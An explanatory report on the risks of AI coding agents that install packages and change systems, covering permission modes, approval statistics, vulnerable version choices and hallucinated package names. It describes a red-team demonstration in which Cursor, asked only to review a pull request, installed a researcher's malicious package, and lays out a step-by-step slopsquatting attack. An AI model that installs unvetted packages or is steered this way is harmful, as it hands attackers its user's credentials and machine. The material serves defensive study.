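# Risks of AI agents that install software and change systems on their own

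## How does a coding agent differ from a tool that only suggests code?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by running commands and editing files in a loop, with little or no human action between steps. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. A developer gives the agent a goal in ordinary English, such as fixing a bug or setting up someone else's project. The agent reads and edits the files, downloads any third-party software it needs, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

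Earlier language model tools for programmers suggested a line or a function while the developer typed, and the suggestion had no effect until a person accepted it and ran it. A coding agent acts on the computer directly, so a bad action may already have run a package (third-party code that a project needs), deleted a file, or changed the configuration of a live server. Nearly every risk of letting agents install software and change systems comes from this difference.

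### One task, done twice

Suppose a company has a Python client program that fetches prices from a remote service and crashes whenever the service is briefly unavailable. Someone has the small job of adding retry logic, so that the program waits a moment, tries again, and gives up after five attempts.

With a suggestion tool, the developer opens the file and starts a new function. The tool proposes a dozen lines that use tenacity, an existing Python package for retries. The developer can ignore the proposal, change it or accept it. Accepting it adds text to the file but doesn't run anything. If tenacity isn't on the machine yet, the program stops with an error at the line that imports it. The developer then has to type the install command by hand, and so reads the package's name at least once but may not check it. Then the developer runs the tests, saves the change and opens a pull request,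 which asks colleagues to review the change before it joins the shared code.

A developer using a coding agent types "add retry logic to this client". The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model that sentence and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to read the client's source file. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, reads the file and adds the contents to the conversation. The model then outputs a tool call to edit the file, and the harness checks the permission, makes the edit and returns the result. The next tool call is to run the tests. They fail because the `tenacity` package is missing, and the harness returns the error message to the model. The model then outputs a call to run `pip install tenacity`, and the harness checks the permission, runs the command and returns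 the log. After another round or two of testing and editing, the agent saves the change, uploads it to the shared repository and opens the pull request itself.

A coding agent uses each result to decide what to do next, so nobody can list its steps in advance. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, a write-up of attacks that its researchers presented in 2025, says that, for agents in general, the same request may lead to a different sequence of commands each time. With a tool that only suggests code, a person could step in between one result and the next decision.

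| Moment | With a suggestion tool | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | The developer decides what to write | The developer words the task; some agents show a plan and wait for approval |
| New code enters a file | The developer accepts or rejects it | The harness asks first, or writes it unasked, depending on its settings |
| A package installation | The developer types the command | The harness asks, or a second model decides, or the command simply runs |
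| The code runs | The developer starts it | As for the installation; a person who is watching can also interrupt |
| The change goes to colleagues | The developer opens the pull request | The agent can open it |
| The change joins the shared code | A reviewer approves it | A reviewer approves it, unless the project merges automatically |

A suggestion tool needs a person to carry out every step in that table. An agent can carry out all of them itself if the settings in its harness allow it. Anthropic's documentation explains that permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model. Instructions in the prompt or in the project's file of standing instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows. So if a user writes "ask me before you install anything", the model may still try to install something, but a rule in the harness can block the installation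 even then.

### What an install does, and when the package's code runs

`pip install tenacity` looks like a single action, but pip, the standard package manager for Python, has several things to settle before it finishes.

It begins with the name. pip ignores capitals and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as equivalent, so `azure-core` and `Azure_Core` lead to the same project. `azurecore`, with no separator at all, is a different name, and a different person may own it. (That pair is one of the cases with which Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested agents.)

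pip then looks the name up in a registry, a server that offers packages for download. For Python the default is PyPI; for JavaScript it is the npm registry. A project's own files can name a different registry or add a second one. Where there are two, pip pools them and takes the best version it finds on either, whereas uv, a newer Python package manager, by default stops at the first registry that carries the name. The difference matters because whoever runs an added registry can list a well-known name there with a higher version number.

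The package manager then picks the newest compatible version, which may be an hour old, unless something restricts the choice. The manifest, the file that lists a project's packages, can narrow the range of versions. A lockfile records the exact versions that the project used last time, but it only constrains packages that are already in it, and the package that an agent adds to solve a new problem usually isn't.

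The command on the screen names only tenacity, but the procedure then repeats for every package that tenacity needs, and for every package that those need. Developers call these transitive dependencies. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of npm by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

Whether any of this third-party code runs during installation depends on the language and the file format. A Python package can come as a source distribution or a wheel. The receiving machine has to build a source distribution, which runs code that the package supplies, traditionally in a file named `setup.py`. A wheel is already built, so pip only unpacks it, and the package's code first runs when a program imports it.

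That rule needs two qualifications. First, pip normally picks a wheel if one suits the machine, but if the newest suitable version exists only as a source distribution, pip builds it without prompting the user. It may run the build code just to determine the package's dependencies. Second, a wheel can contain a small configuration file of a type that Python reads every time it starts, and Python executes some lines in these files. That code runs the next time Python starts, even if nothing imports the package.

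A JavaScript package's manifest can list install scripts, which are commands the package manager runs before, during or after installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile components for the local machine.

| Package manager | Package code that runs during installation, by default | Package code that runs later |
|---|---|---|
| pip | The build code of source distributions; none from wheels | The package's own code, on import |
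| uv | As for pip | As for pip |
| npm (version 11, at its release in December 2024) | The install scripts of every package in the tree, transitive ones included | The package's own code, when a program loads it |
| pnpm (version 10, January 2025, and later) | None from dependencies, unless the project has approved that package's scripts | As for npm |

pip and uv both have options that refuse source distributions, and npm has one that ignores install scripts. pnpm, an alternative to npm, ran dependencies' scripts too until version 10, so an older copy of it still behaves like npm did. Anyone relying on one of these defaults should look it up for the version on their machine.

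For an agent, only a few seconds separate install time from import time, because the agent runs a test right after installing a package, and the test imports it. Bagmar and Saraf used an ordinary setup prompt in their experiments, asking every agent to install all dependencies and then import the main module to check that the setup worked. With a request like this, installing from a wheel delays malicious code only until the import.

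### The agent has its user's access

NVIDIA defines an agent of this kind as running with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. On a developer's laptop, that can include every project in the home directory, the keys for logging in to servers, access tokens for the company's cloud account stored in environment variables, and a connection to the internal network. Any program the agent starts inherits this access and passes it on to any program it starts in turn. The operating system treats an install script three levels down the dependency tree like any other program the user runs.

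Bagmar and Saraf describe an attack that involved no agent. A malicious package on the public registry had the same name as torchtriton, an internal dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and was installed in its place. It copied login keys and environment variables from the machines of people who ran the standard install command. Agents did not create this exposure, but they run the same command with the same access, and they run it more often.

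Some agents run by default in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and credentials a process can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a documentation page, describes two phases for the cloud version of Codex. In the setup phase, the machine has network access for installing the packages that the project lists, and it also holds any secrets that the user has configured. The system removes the secrets before the agent phase, which is offline by default. This keeps the secrets from the agent but not from packages whose code runs during setup, when the machine has both the secrets and network access.

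Teams have traditionally relied on pull-request review to catch a bad dependency. A reviewer of the retry change sees a new import, one more line in the manifest and perhaps a long change to the lockfile, and can refuse to merge them. But by then tenacity and its dependencies have already run on the machine where the agent did the work. Refusing the merge protects the shared code and anyone who would have installed it later, but not that machine.

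NVIDIA researchers showed that a coding agent can install a malicious package when a user asks it only to review code. They set up a test repository and opened a pull request that added their own package, with a command in its `setup.py`, to the project's dependencies. A user then asked Cursor, with its auto-run feature on, to review the open pull requests. To test the proposed change, Cursor fetched it and ran `pip install` on its list of requirements, which gave the researchers control of the user's computer. Cursor had refused their cruder first attempt, which used a download command in plain sight. This 2025 demonstration used a repository built for the purpose, so it shows how such an attack can unfold but not how often one would succeed.

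### Which actions still wait for a person

Claude Code offers several permission modes. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files and run common file commands, including the delete command, in the working directory without asking. In Plan mode, it can read, explore and draft a plan, but it does not change source files until the user approves. Bypass mode removes nearly all approval prompts. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

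Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which Claude Code asked before running commands or changing files. Research on Claude Code from before August 2026 may therefore not reflect the current default. Bagmar and Saraf's paper, for example, describes a harness that shows each command to the user for approval.

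In Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent is technically able to do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. Under the usual preset, as OpenAI documented it in June 2026, Codex reads, edits and runs commands inside the project folder automatically, with the network off, and asks before it touches files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. In the retry example, Codex would make the edits and run the tests the first time without asking, then ask before running `pip install tenacity`. The user can then approve that one action or, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* notes, that type of action for the rest of the session. Two other settings reduce how often Codex asks the user. One sends approval requests to a separate reviewing agent, and the other, with the alias `--yolo`, turns off both the sandbox and the approvals.

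*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey from May 2026, classified what triggers an approval request in 15 systems and found that most of them ask about single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of the plan and then of the finished pull request, and everything that an install does happens between those two requests.

When a coding agent asks the user to approve a single command, such as `pip install tenacity`, the prompt doesn't list the transitive dependencies or install scripts. Often it couldn't, because the package manager hasn't worked them out yet. A user who approves the command therefore also approves code from packages whose names they have never seen.

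### How often people say no

According to the companies' own figures, users very seldom reject a coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them.

That number is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive user also approves 97. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern routine commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewing agent in Codex and gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 crossed its boundary, and the reviewing agent, which cannot get tired, approved 713 of them, or 99%. The two companies count different kinds of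 request, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but a high approval rate can clearly occur without an inattentive reviewer.

In the same snapshot, the reviewing agent left few decisions for people. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer 720 requests. The reviewing agent refused seven requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

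Anthropic has a better argument in the comparison with plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them. Evidently the same people do push back when they have something in front of them that they can assess. (A plan also invites objections that have nothing to do with safety, such as taste or scope, so part of the gap is probably just that.)

The strongest evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a developer who writes about these tools, pointed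 out that this still lets 11% through, but he accepts the claim that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

The rate may be somewhat better in real work, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also published the result to support its own product change, due to start a week later. The decline over a session is harder to explain by a lack of stakes, though it could arise partly because only people who click quickly reach fifty prompts. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for the prompt to be a dependable check.

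Independent researchers have confirmed little of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the idea that people review less closely as requests pile up is still one of the hypotheses for future work.

These figures cover only prompts that appear, and many never do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, according to the same announcement. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, though its wording leaves it unclear whether those are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. A user who allows every command beginning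 with `python` in order to run a few test scripts also allows package installation, because `python -m pip install` begins with `python`. Such rules apply in every mode except auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with `python`. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

In an Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full auto-approval, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study's text. So some of the checking has moved from approving actions beforehand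 to watching and stepping in. This may well work better for a refactoring that drifts off course over ten minutes, but it leaves no time to stop a package's install script that finishes in two seconds.

Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents had done. The paper advises teams to treat reviewing code and approving an agent's actions as separate checks.

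### What has happened to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of pull-request review under heavy use of AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI tools to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

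The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level of early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received written comments from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

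Code quality did not get worse on the available measures. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed about flat across the company, with a slight decline. Individual developers' share of reverts did not rise after they started using AI tools. In the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the simple view that software quickly breaks more often when people read less of the code.

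He and colleagues read the revert data as evidence against a *sudden* drop in quality. Reverts don't capture defects that nobody has traced yet or a slow loss of maintainability. The company applies the AI label itself, perhaps more readily to safe changes. It is also an unusually favourable place for such tools, with unlimited budgets and many new repositories. The review figures track one company over time, with no comparison company, so they can't show that the tools caused the decline in review. That decline affected AI-authored and other pull requests alike. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, and that reviewers took about 20% longer over them.

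The revert rate has a more basic limit as a measure of installation risk, because it covers only code that reached the shared repository. If a package copied an access token from the agent's machine before the pull request existed, nobody would revert anything and the rate would not change. He and colleagues' result is good news about merged code, but it gives almost no information about what ran while the agent was producing that code.

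Evidence from open-source projects is patchier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. In 332 active repositories, the review rate for AI pull requests was 3 to 12 percentage points lower than for others, with a median gap of 8. The gap was no longer consistent when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a human and an AI together closed without any explicit review, and that 67.5% of them came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Closed pull requests include abandoned ones as well as merged ones, so these figures don't show how much unread code entered projects. But the same study found that contributors with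 little ownership got their joint human-and-AI changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes by humans alone.

### Did people check packages before?

Few developers ever inspected packages before installing them, which is a good objection to much of the argument above, since it assumes that they did. Even Bagmar and Saraf, who regard agents as a serious new danger, cite research that finds developers judge packages by reputation and don't review the code, and that no mainstream package manager lets them verify a package's authenticity before installing it.

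Well before coding agents existed, a researcher named Tschacher published packages with misspelled names in three package ecosystems and counted 45,334 installations in two weeks. More than 960 requirements files on GitHub list tdqm, a misspelling of the popular progress-bar package tqdm. An obsolete stub named sklearn still gets 1.7 million downloads a month from users who want scikit-learn. Tschacher's count is a clean measure of human carelessness, but theла other two figures are not, because they date from June 2026 and include copied repositories, automated servers and some agents.

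According to Bagmar and Saraf, a coding agent removes the short pause before a developer presses enter, when the developer might notice a strange registry address or a misspelled name. They think this pause kept an otherwise unguarded step survivable. This is plausible, but they give no figure for how often the pause caught anything. The closest figure is probably Anthropic's 13.6%, which was for *clearly* dangerous commands. A missing hyphen in a package name should be much harder to spot.

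The objection seems largely right about human vigilance, and it lowers the estimate of how much safety is lost per install when an agent takes over. It is weaker against the increase in the number of installs. A developer adds a package by hand now and then, usually after reading something about it, while an agent adds one whenever an error message suggests it, at any hour. The files that prompt the agent may also come from strangers, some of whom plant instructions for the model to follow (prompt injection).

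No automatic check has replaced the pause either. Bagmar and Saraf examined four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot's command-line tool. None of them looked up a package in its registry, compared its version with a list of known vulnerabilities or verified its source before running the install command. Each relied on a person to notice a bad package or on the model not to choose one.

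## How often do agents choose vulnerable, outdated or unneeded packages?

Neither the harness nor the user reliably checks a package before it runs, so much of the risk depends on which package the model picks. Even a genuine package from the right registry can be a bad choice if the version is vulnerable or outdated, or if the project doesn't need it.

A known-vulnerable version is a release with a security flaw that was already public when the agent chose it. Public databases list such flaws, mostly under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. A stale version is any release older than the package's latest stable one. Stale versions don't always have known flaws, and even the latest release may have one that its maintainers haven't fixed yet. A dependency is unneeded if the project's existing packages or the language's standard library would have provided the same functions.

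Passing tests don't show whether a package is vulnerable, outdated or unneeded, because tests check whether the code behaves as intended. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, give the example of version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a Python encryption package. It installs without an error and works with the generated code, but it has seven known CVEs. A test would fail only if someone had written it to trigger one of those flaws. Tests also miss unneeded packages. If an agent fixes date parsing by adding a second date parser to a project that already has one, the tests pass just as they would if it had used the first.

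### Known-vulnerable versions in public pull requests

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They searched for edits to manifests and classified each package change as an addition, removal or version update. For every added or updated package, they queried a vulnerability database and counted only flaws that had become public before the author opened the pull request.

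Agents made 53,277 of the 117,062 package changes in the study. Of the agents' changes, 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those for which a patched release already existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major-version upgrade to repair | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
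| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a known-vulnerable version one and a half times as often as people did, or about eight more times per thousand choices. The row on major versions may matter more to whoever has to fix the vulnerable choices, because fixing more than a third of the agents' can mean rewriting code. By convention, a change in the first number of a version, as from 1.8 to 2.0, means that code written for the old version may stop working. *Update from Hell* (2026), a test of coding agents on difficult upgrades, notes that a new version can change a package's functions or build requirements, and that a project's existing tests may miss the resulting faults.

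However, 23.3% of the vulnerabilities introduced by people's choices were rated critical, the highest severity grade, compared with 12.0% for agents. The absolute numbers were nearly equal, at 305 for people and 290 for agents.

### Is the human comparison fair?

Singla and colleagues present the human figures only as context, because they don't know whether people and agents were working on similar tasks. The raw counts suggest they weren't, since the human pull requests contain 63,785 package changes, or 9.6 each, compared with 1.6 for agents. People also brought in more known-vulnerable versions per pull request, about 10 for every 100, compared with fewer than 3 for agents.

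The rate per package is the better measure of how well an agent or person chooses packages, but if a few very large pull requests supply much of the human total, the 1.64% mostly reflects the habits of a few projects. Singla and colleagues give no margin of error that would show how much this matters.

The net figures are even less reliable. A developer who opens a pull request just to replace vulnerable packages will fix many and introduce hardly any, and people may do more of this work themselves than they hand to agents. Some pull requests counted as human may also come from update bots such as Dependabot, which raise version numbers, often to close a published flaw. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced the dataset in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* and drew the human comparison set from pull requests that coding agents had not created, a criterion that by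 itself would include update bots. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026), in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, plan a study of the same repositories that puts bots in a separate category.

There is some evidence that the human data doesn't contain many of Dependabot's pull requests. Only 15.8% of the human changes are updates, whereas a set full of Dependabot's pull requests would consist mostly of updates, unless a few huge human pull requests accounted for most of the changes. People's lead in fixing vulnerable packages also doesn't come purely from making more changes. Only removals and updates can fix a vulnerable package, and 5.85% of people's did so, compared with 2.82% of agents'.

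A fairer test would compare pull requests that the same people made with and without an agent in the same projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) did this for pull requests in general, matching 567 made with Claude Code to 567 made without it. Applying the same design to package choices would control for differences between projects and developers, but not between tasks.

The data are also old for this field. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the agents' pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. Almost two-thirds come from Codex, which launched in May 2025. Rooijendijk and colleagues count just 459 from Claude Code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out that repositories entered the dataset because somebody used a coding agent there, so they aren't a random sample of GitHub.

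The 2.46% figure is still useful as a rough estimate. In the first half of 2025, about one in 40 of the versions that agents chose had a known flaw, usually with a patched release available. Agents plausibly chose somewhat worse than people. But the data don't establish that agents make projects less secure while people make them more secure, because that result depends heavily on whether agents or people were given the security work.

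### Stale versions in 2026

A more recent paper, *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), tests a tool of the same name that blocks outdated package versions, and also records what agents do without it. It uses 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems, and each task is built around one of the ecosystem's most downloaded packages. The prompts ask for a feature and never mention a package. For example, one asks for a new Python project for heavy numerical computations and leaves the agent to decide whether to use NumPy, the usual package for that. Two agents did every task three times: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, another harness, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

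Sharma and colleagues left out runs in which the agent declared no package. They counted a run as stale if the agent's declaration ruled out the latest release as of 2 October 2026. So `requests==2.31.0` is stale once version 2.34.2 exists, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it permits the newer version.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
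| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for more than half of the stale runs. It is a continuous integration (CI) service, which automatically builds, tests and sometimes publishes software when a repository changes. Its configuration files call ready-made steps by name and version, and both agents always wrote an old version, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when v7.0.1 was current. Without GitHub Actions, the rates drop to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. A tag like `v4` is also less serious than an exact old version, because the project gets any fixes the maintainers still release for version 4.

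These percentages can't serve as an update of Singla and colleagues' 2.46%, because Sharma and colleagues didn't check which of the outdated versions had known flaws. They cite earlier research in which systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security issues. But some of the old versions in their runs were sensible choices. Both agents picked an old release of a Go package because later releases need a newer version of Go than the machine had. They also picked old versions of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on a very old version of Java.

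The 146 runs also carry not much more information than the roughly 50 tasks behind them, since Opus had 14 stale runs in each of the three rounds. There was no human group for comparison either, and developers' packages are often old. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. But packages in existing projects often go stale because nobody updates them after new releases, whereas the agents chose packages that were already stale.

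### Why agents write old version numbers

The transcripts of these runs suggest that whether an agent chooses an outdated version depends mostly on whether it looks the version up or recalls it. Commands such as `npm install`, `uv add` and `go get` can fetch the latest version number from the registry and write it into the manifest, so the agent doesn't need to know it. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote its version tags from memory. This is how the same model could use outdated versions in every GitHub Actions run and in no Python run.

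In 24 of 30 Maven runs, Opus queried Maven Central, the main Java registry, before writing the manifest. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly to find the version of a single framework, and filled in the other packages from memory. In all three runs of one task, it specified version 5.11.4 of a testing package whose latest release was 6.1.3.

Looking up package versions doesn't always help. DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated search index for Maven Central. In another run, it saw that the latest release of a MySQL connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

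Models recall older package versions than their training data would require. Wang and colleagues gave ten models, without a harness, 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. In one setting, they asked the models to write a version number next to every package they imported. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the training cutoff, the date the model's training data end. Qwen3.5 had the most recent cutoff (January 2026) and the longest lag, with a median version from June 2023.

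Wang and colleagues attribute this to years-old releases appearing in far more documentation and manifests than recent ones. Models from different companies presumably learn from much of the same text, which would explain why they converge on the same versions. For `requests`, a popular Python package with more than 50 published versions, 75% of the version numbers the models gave were 2.31.0. Reliance on memory could also explain why a high share of the vulnerable versions agents chose in public pull requests were a whole major version away from a fix.

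In the same setting, between 37% and 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one package version with a known flaw. These figures overstate how badly the models chose, because Wang and colleagues only used packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, and where a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted its flaws too. When they asked for a manifest instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of packages, yet 22% of the resulting versions had a known flaw, so most of those flaws must have been in the latest releases. Django 6.0.1, the vulnerable version counted most often overall, came out after the training data of at least nine of the ten models ended.

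For each model, 72% to 91% of the flaws were public before its cutoff, so a lack of recent news isn't the main reason for the vulnerable choices. A model may well have learned from text about a flaw and text about a version but be unable to connect the two when it writes a manifest. Asking the models to avoid versions with known flaws made almost no difference, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share of affected tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers put a suitable version of each package into the prompt (the newest one without a known flaw, if there was one), the share fell to between 11% and 28%, so the models can use the information if they have it.

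Wang and colleagues make no claim about agents, which can run a package manager to find the latest release. Their results probably apply best when an agent types a version from memory. Even when an agent uses a package manager, the tool doesn't necessarily report flaws in the latest release, and the harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf examined didn't check for them either.

### Do agents add packages that a project doesn't need?

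*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that agents rarely added new packages. Of 26,760 agent pull requests from the dataset that Singla and colleagues used, only 345 (1.3%) added one, although 21.8% imported an external package somewhere in their code. Agents therefore seem to work mostly with the packages a project already has. The packages they did add were largely for testing and other development work. Twist and Zhang suggest that the low rate may reflect agents' trouble with installing packages rather than caution.

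Twist and Zhang's count of 2,128 additions by agents is hard to reconcile with Singla and colleagues' count of about 24,000. The percentages differ partly because Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while Singla and colleagues' 45% is a share of package changes, and one pull request that sets up a new project can add many packages. Twist and Zhang also covered only JavaScript and TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, while Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems. But the languages Twist and Zhang left out account for only a fifth of the pull requests, and the number of additions per pull request still differs by a factor of nine.

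Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two teams extracted packages. Both used pattern matching, and Twist and Zhang had only fragments of each file, though they checked 100 fragments per language by hand. In 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, they found only nine that add a package, and those nine add more than ten packages each on average. Their search seems to have found new projects, where the whole manifest is visible, and missed the ordinary pull requests that add a single line. Singla and colleagues may have counted too many additions, for instance if some version changes registered as a removal plus an addition. Until somebody reconciles the two counts, the rate at which agents add packages is uncertain by almost a factor of ten.

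Twist and Zhang also report that 75.0% of the added packages came with a version number, from 46.9% in C# to 100% in Go and in JavaScript and TypeScript. They call this good practice, which it is for rebuilding the same software later. But it is little evidence of safety, because a version recalled from memory may well be older than the one the package manager would have picked.

Neither study measured whether the projects needed the packages. Singla and colleagues say that the dataset doesn't show this, and they propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would. In some tasks, the project already includes a suitable package, and an agent loses points for adding another. In others, the standard library is enough. Some tasks do require a new package. In a task on checking digital signatures, for example, an agent fails if it writes its own cryptography. They also plan pairs of tasks that differ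 only in whether the project already has the package. They have published the design but no results for any agent.

In 21 of 30 runs without the YUL tool, Opus finished without declaring any package, even though Sharma and colleagues had built all ten npm tasks around very popular packages. This is limited evidence, and they don't report how good the code Opus wrote instead was.

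## What happens when a model names a package that does not exist?

Models produce package names from memory, as they do version numbers, and some of these names belong to no package. Such a name is called a hallucinated package. When an agent runs `pip install` on one, pip requests it from the registry, gets a "not found" error and installs nothing. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, gives an example. After a small web application written by OpenAI's Deep Research crashed, Deep Research recommended installing a missing package, whose name combined the name of a real web framework with the package's supposed function. The install failed because PyPI had no package of that name.

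The attempt did no damage because nobody had registered the name. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. If an attacker has registered the name, the same command installs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term Park credits to Seth Larson. The term plays on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a real package's name and waits for somebody to make that typo.

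### Why invented names sound real

Package names follow patterns, and a model that has learned a pattern can fill it in with words that no real package uses. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, prints an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was writing JavaScript code to collect monitoring data. One of the packages it loaded was `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, which exists. Another was `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which doesn't, although it has the same parts in the same order. (Nobody can exploit this one, because outsiders can't publish under a prefix like `@opentelemetry` that already has an owner.)

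Park found the same splicing in Python, where models joined fragments such as "token" and "guard" into a plausible name. The invented names were concentrated in tasks that called for several new or obscure libraries. Some names came from another language, as when a model reads about an npm plugin and then uses its name in a Python project, though no Python package has that name.

Import statements cause a different kind of confusion, because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing. Raj and Sahu (2026) point out in *Names Can Hurt* that a program containing `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, and `import PIL` needs `Pillow`. The import line is correct, but `pip install cv2` requests a different package from the registry, which anyone might own. Agents may be prone to this mistake because Python's error message for a missing module gives only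 the import name, so the agent has to work out the package name.

### The attack, step by step

1. The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to one or more models and collects the package names in the answers.
2. The attacker checks which of those names nobody has registered.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one or more of them.
4. Later, a developer asks a model a similar question, and the model produces one of the names.
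5. The developer or the agent runs the install command. The registry now has a package of that name, so the command succeeds.
6. The package's code runs, either during the installation or when a program first imports it.

The attacker does not have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. The main expense is asking the questions in the first step, and Churilov estimates that collecting about 200,000 answers cost $1,160.

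### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Hallucinated names made up 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. According to Churilov, 81% of these names each came from only one model, and the rest came from two or more.

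In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions, once each, and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked every name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as hallucinated if no such package existed when the model produced it. A "mention" in the table is one reference to a package, in an import or an install command.

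| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers with at least one hallucinated package |
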